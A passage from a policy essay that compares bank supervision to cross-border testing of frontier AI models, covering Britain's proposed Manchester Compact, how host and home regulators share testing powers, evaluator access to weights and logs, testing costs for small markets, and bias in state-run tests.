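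The 1992 Basel standards also made host countries judge home supervisors, but certification would spare a small country from doing so alone. Trade sanctions work best against a small state that depends on trade with the other members. If the American system failed the standard, the other members would have to block American goods made with AI, by now a great many, and few governments would do that to enforce a testing rule. A softer version, in which models from uncertified countries face extra local tests, is more plausible.

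### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Prime Minister presented the country as an honest broker for a global deal on AI. In November the Prime Minister's Office followed with *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which proposes a "Manchester Compact" with four parts: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves beneficial purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

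The announcement does not settle who chooses the independent experts or what happens when a developer turns them away. Host countries would again be relying on the home supervisor if each developer's home country chose the experts, while developers would complain of duplication if every host could send its own. Bank regulators took decades to reach partial answers to this question, and those answers still vary by type of risk.

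Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports British leadership but says the agreement needs the United States and China to join. Those two countries also have the most to lose from foreign inspectors. An agreement without them could still help the other countries coordinate their demands as hosts.

Britain's decision to seek an agreement before passing a law is a bigger weakness. The 1975 Concordat had no legal force either, but the supervisors who signed up to it were dividing powers they already had, such as licensing and closing banks at home. Britain would be negotiating over access to laboratories while its own institute still needs the laboratories' permission. The government could reply that passing a law alone might drive developers away or contradict whatever the G20 agrees, but that would be more persuasive if the G20 were likely to agree soon.

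Burnham's offer to share the institute's expertise with other countries may be worth more than the text of the compact. A country with three AI specialists could not test a frontier model alone but could write questions in its own language for British staff to run. Britain has also promised another £500 million for a package that includes testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protection for public services. However, Britain cannot give other countries access to models that it cannot access itself. The institute has also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Countries that rely on its tests would face the same uncertainty.

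### Objections to giving hosts more power

If 15 governments each tested a model for three weeks before its release, one after another, the tests would last 45 weeks, and the developer would probably have a newer model by then. Simultaneous tests would take three weeks, but the laboratory would have to support 15 teams at once. Banks complained about the same duplication under Basel II, and the same division of work would help here. One team would examine what is common to all the countries, and host regulators would examine only local questions. Many local questions can wait until after release, because they need only ordinary access to the model.

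Each additional person with access to a model's weights is another route by which a hostile state might steal them. This is the best argument against giving every host country the Commission's powers. However, evaluators can work on the laboratory's computers instead of holding their own copy, and the EU's regulation allows this. The regulation's rule on switching off logs is harder to defend. Switching them off hides the test questions from the laboratory, but it could also hide a thief using an evaluator's account. An independent party could keep the logs and open them only if something went wrong.

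A laboratory may skip a small market if a regulator's tests cost too much relative to the revenue there. Suppose a country's tests would cost €3 million in staff time and delay the launch by two months. A laboratory earning €20 million a year there would also lose about €3.3 million in revenue from the delay. The total would be roughly a third of a year's income, and the laboratory would probably still launch. If it earned only €4 million a year, the total would be about €3.7 million, and it might not launch. Developers have withheld models from much larger markets. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, denied rights over its multimodal models to companies based in the EU, so an Irish subsidiary would probably have been shut out even if its American parent was not.

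Small countries can reduce the risk that a laboratory withdraws by acting as a group, as EU members do, or by applying strict rules only to services with many users, as South Korea does. Large foreign banks stayed in the United States after the Federal Reserve made them set up local holding companies, but the American market was too valuable to leave. New Zealand is a more encouraging example, since its Australian-owned banks accepted its outsourcing policy. But those banks already had branches, staff and most of the country's mortgages there, and a laboratory does not have such ties.

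A home state may go easy on its own firms, or use safety tests to discredit foreign ones. The American tests of DeepSeek came from a department whose job includes promoting American business. The results could still be correct, and other countries can check them because the weights are public, but outsiders can't run the same checks on a closed model that an American agency has approved. Host states aren't neutral either, since the Commission would have an interest in Mistral's success if it ever had to restrict Mistral's American competitors.

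EU bank supervisors can take a dispute about a bank's model to the European Banking Authority, but the American and Chinese governments would not let an outside body settle disputes about their laboratories. The most a host country's regulator can realistically get is the evidence behind a foreign test, including the questions and the model's answers, so that its own staff can repeat part of the test and compare the results.
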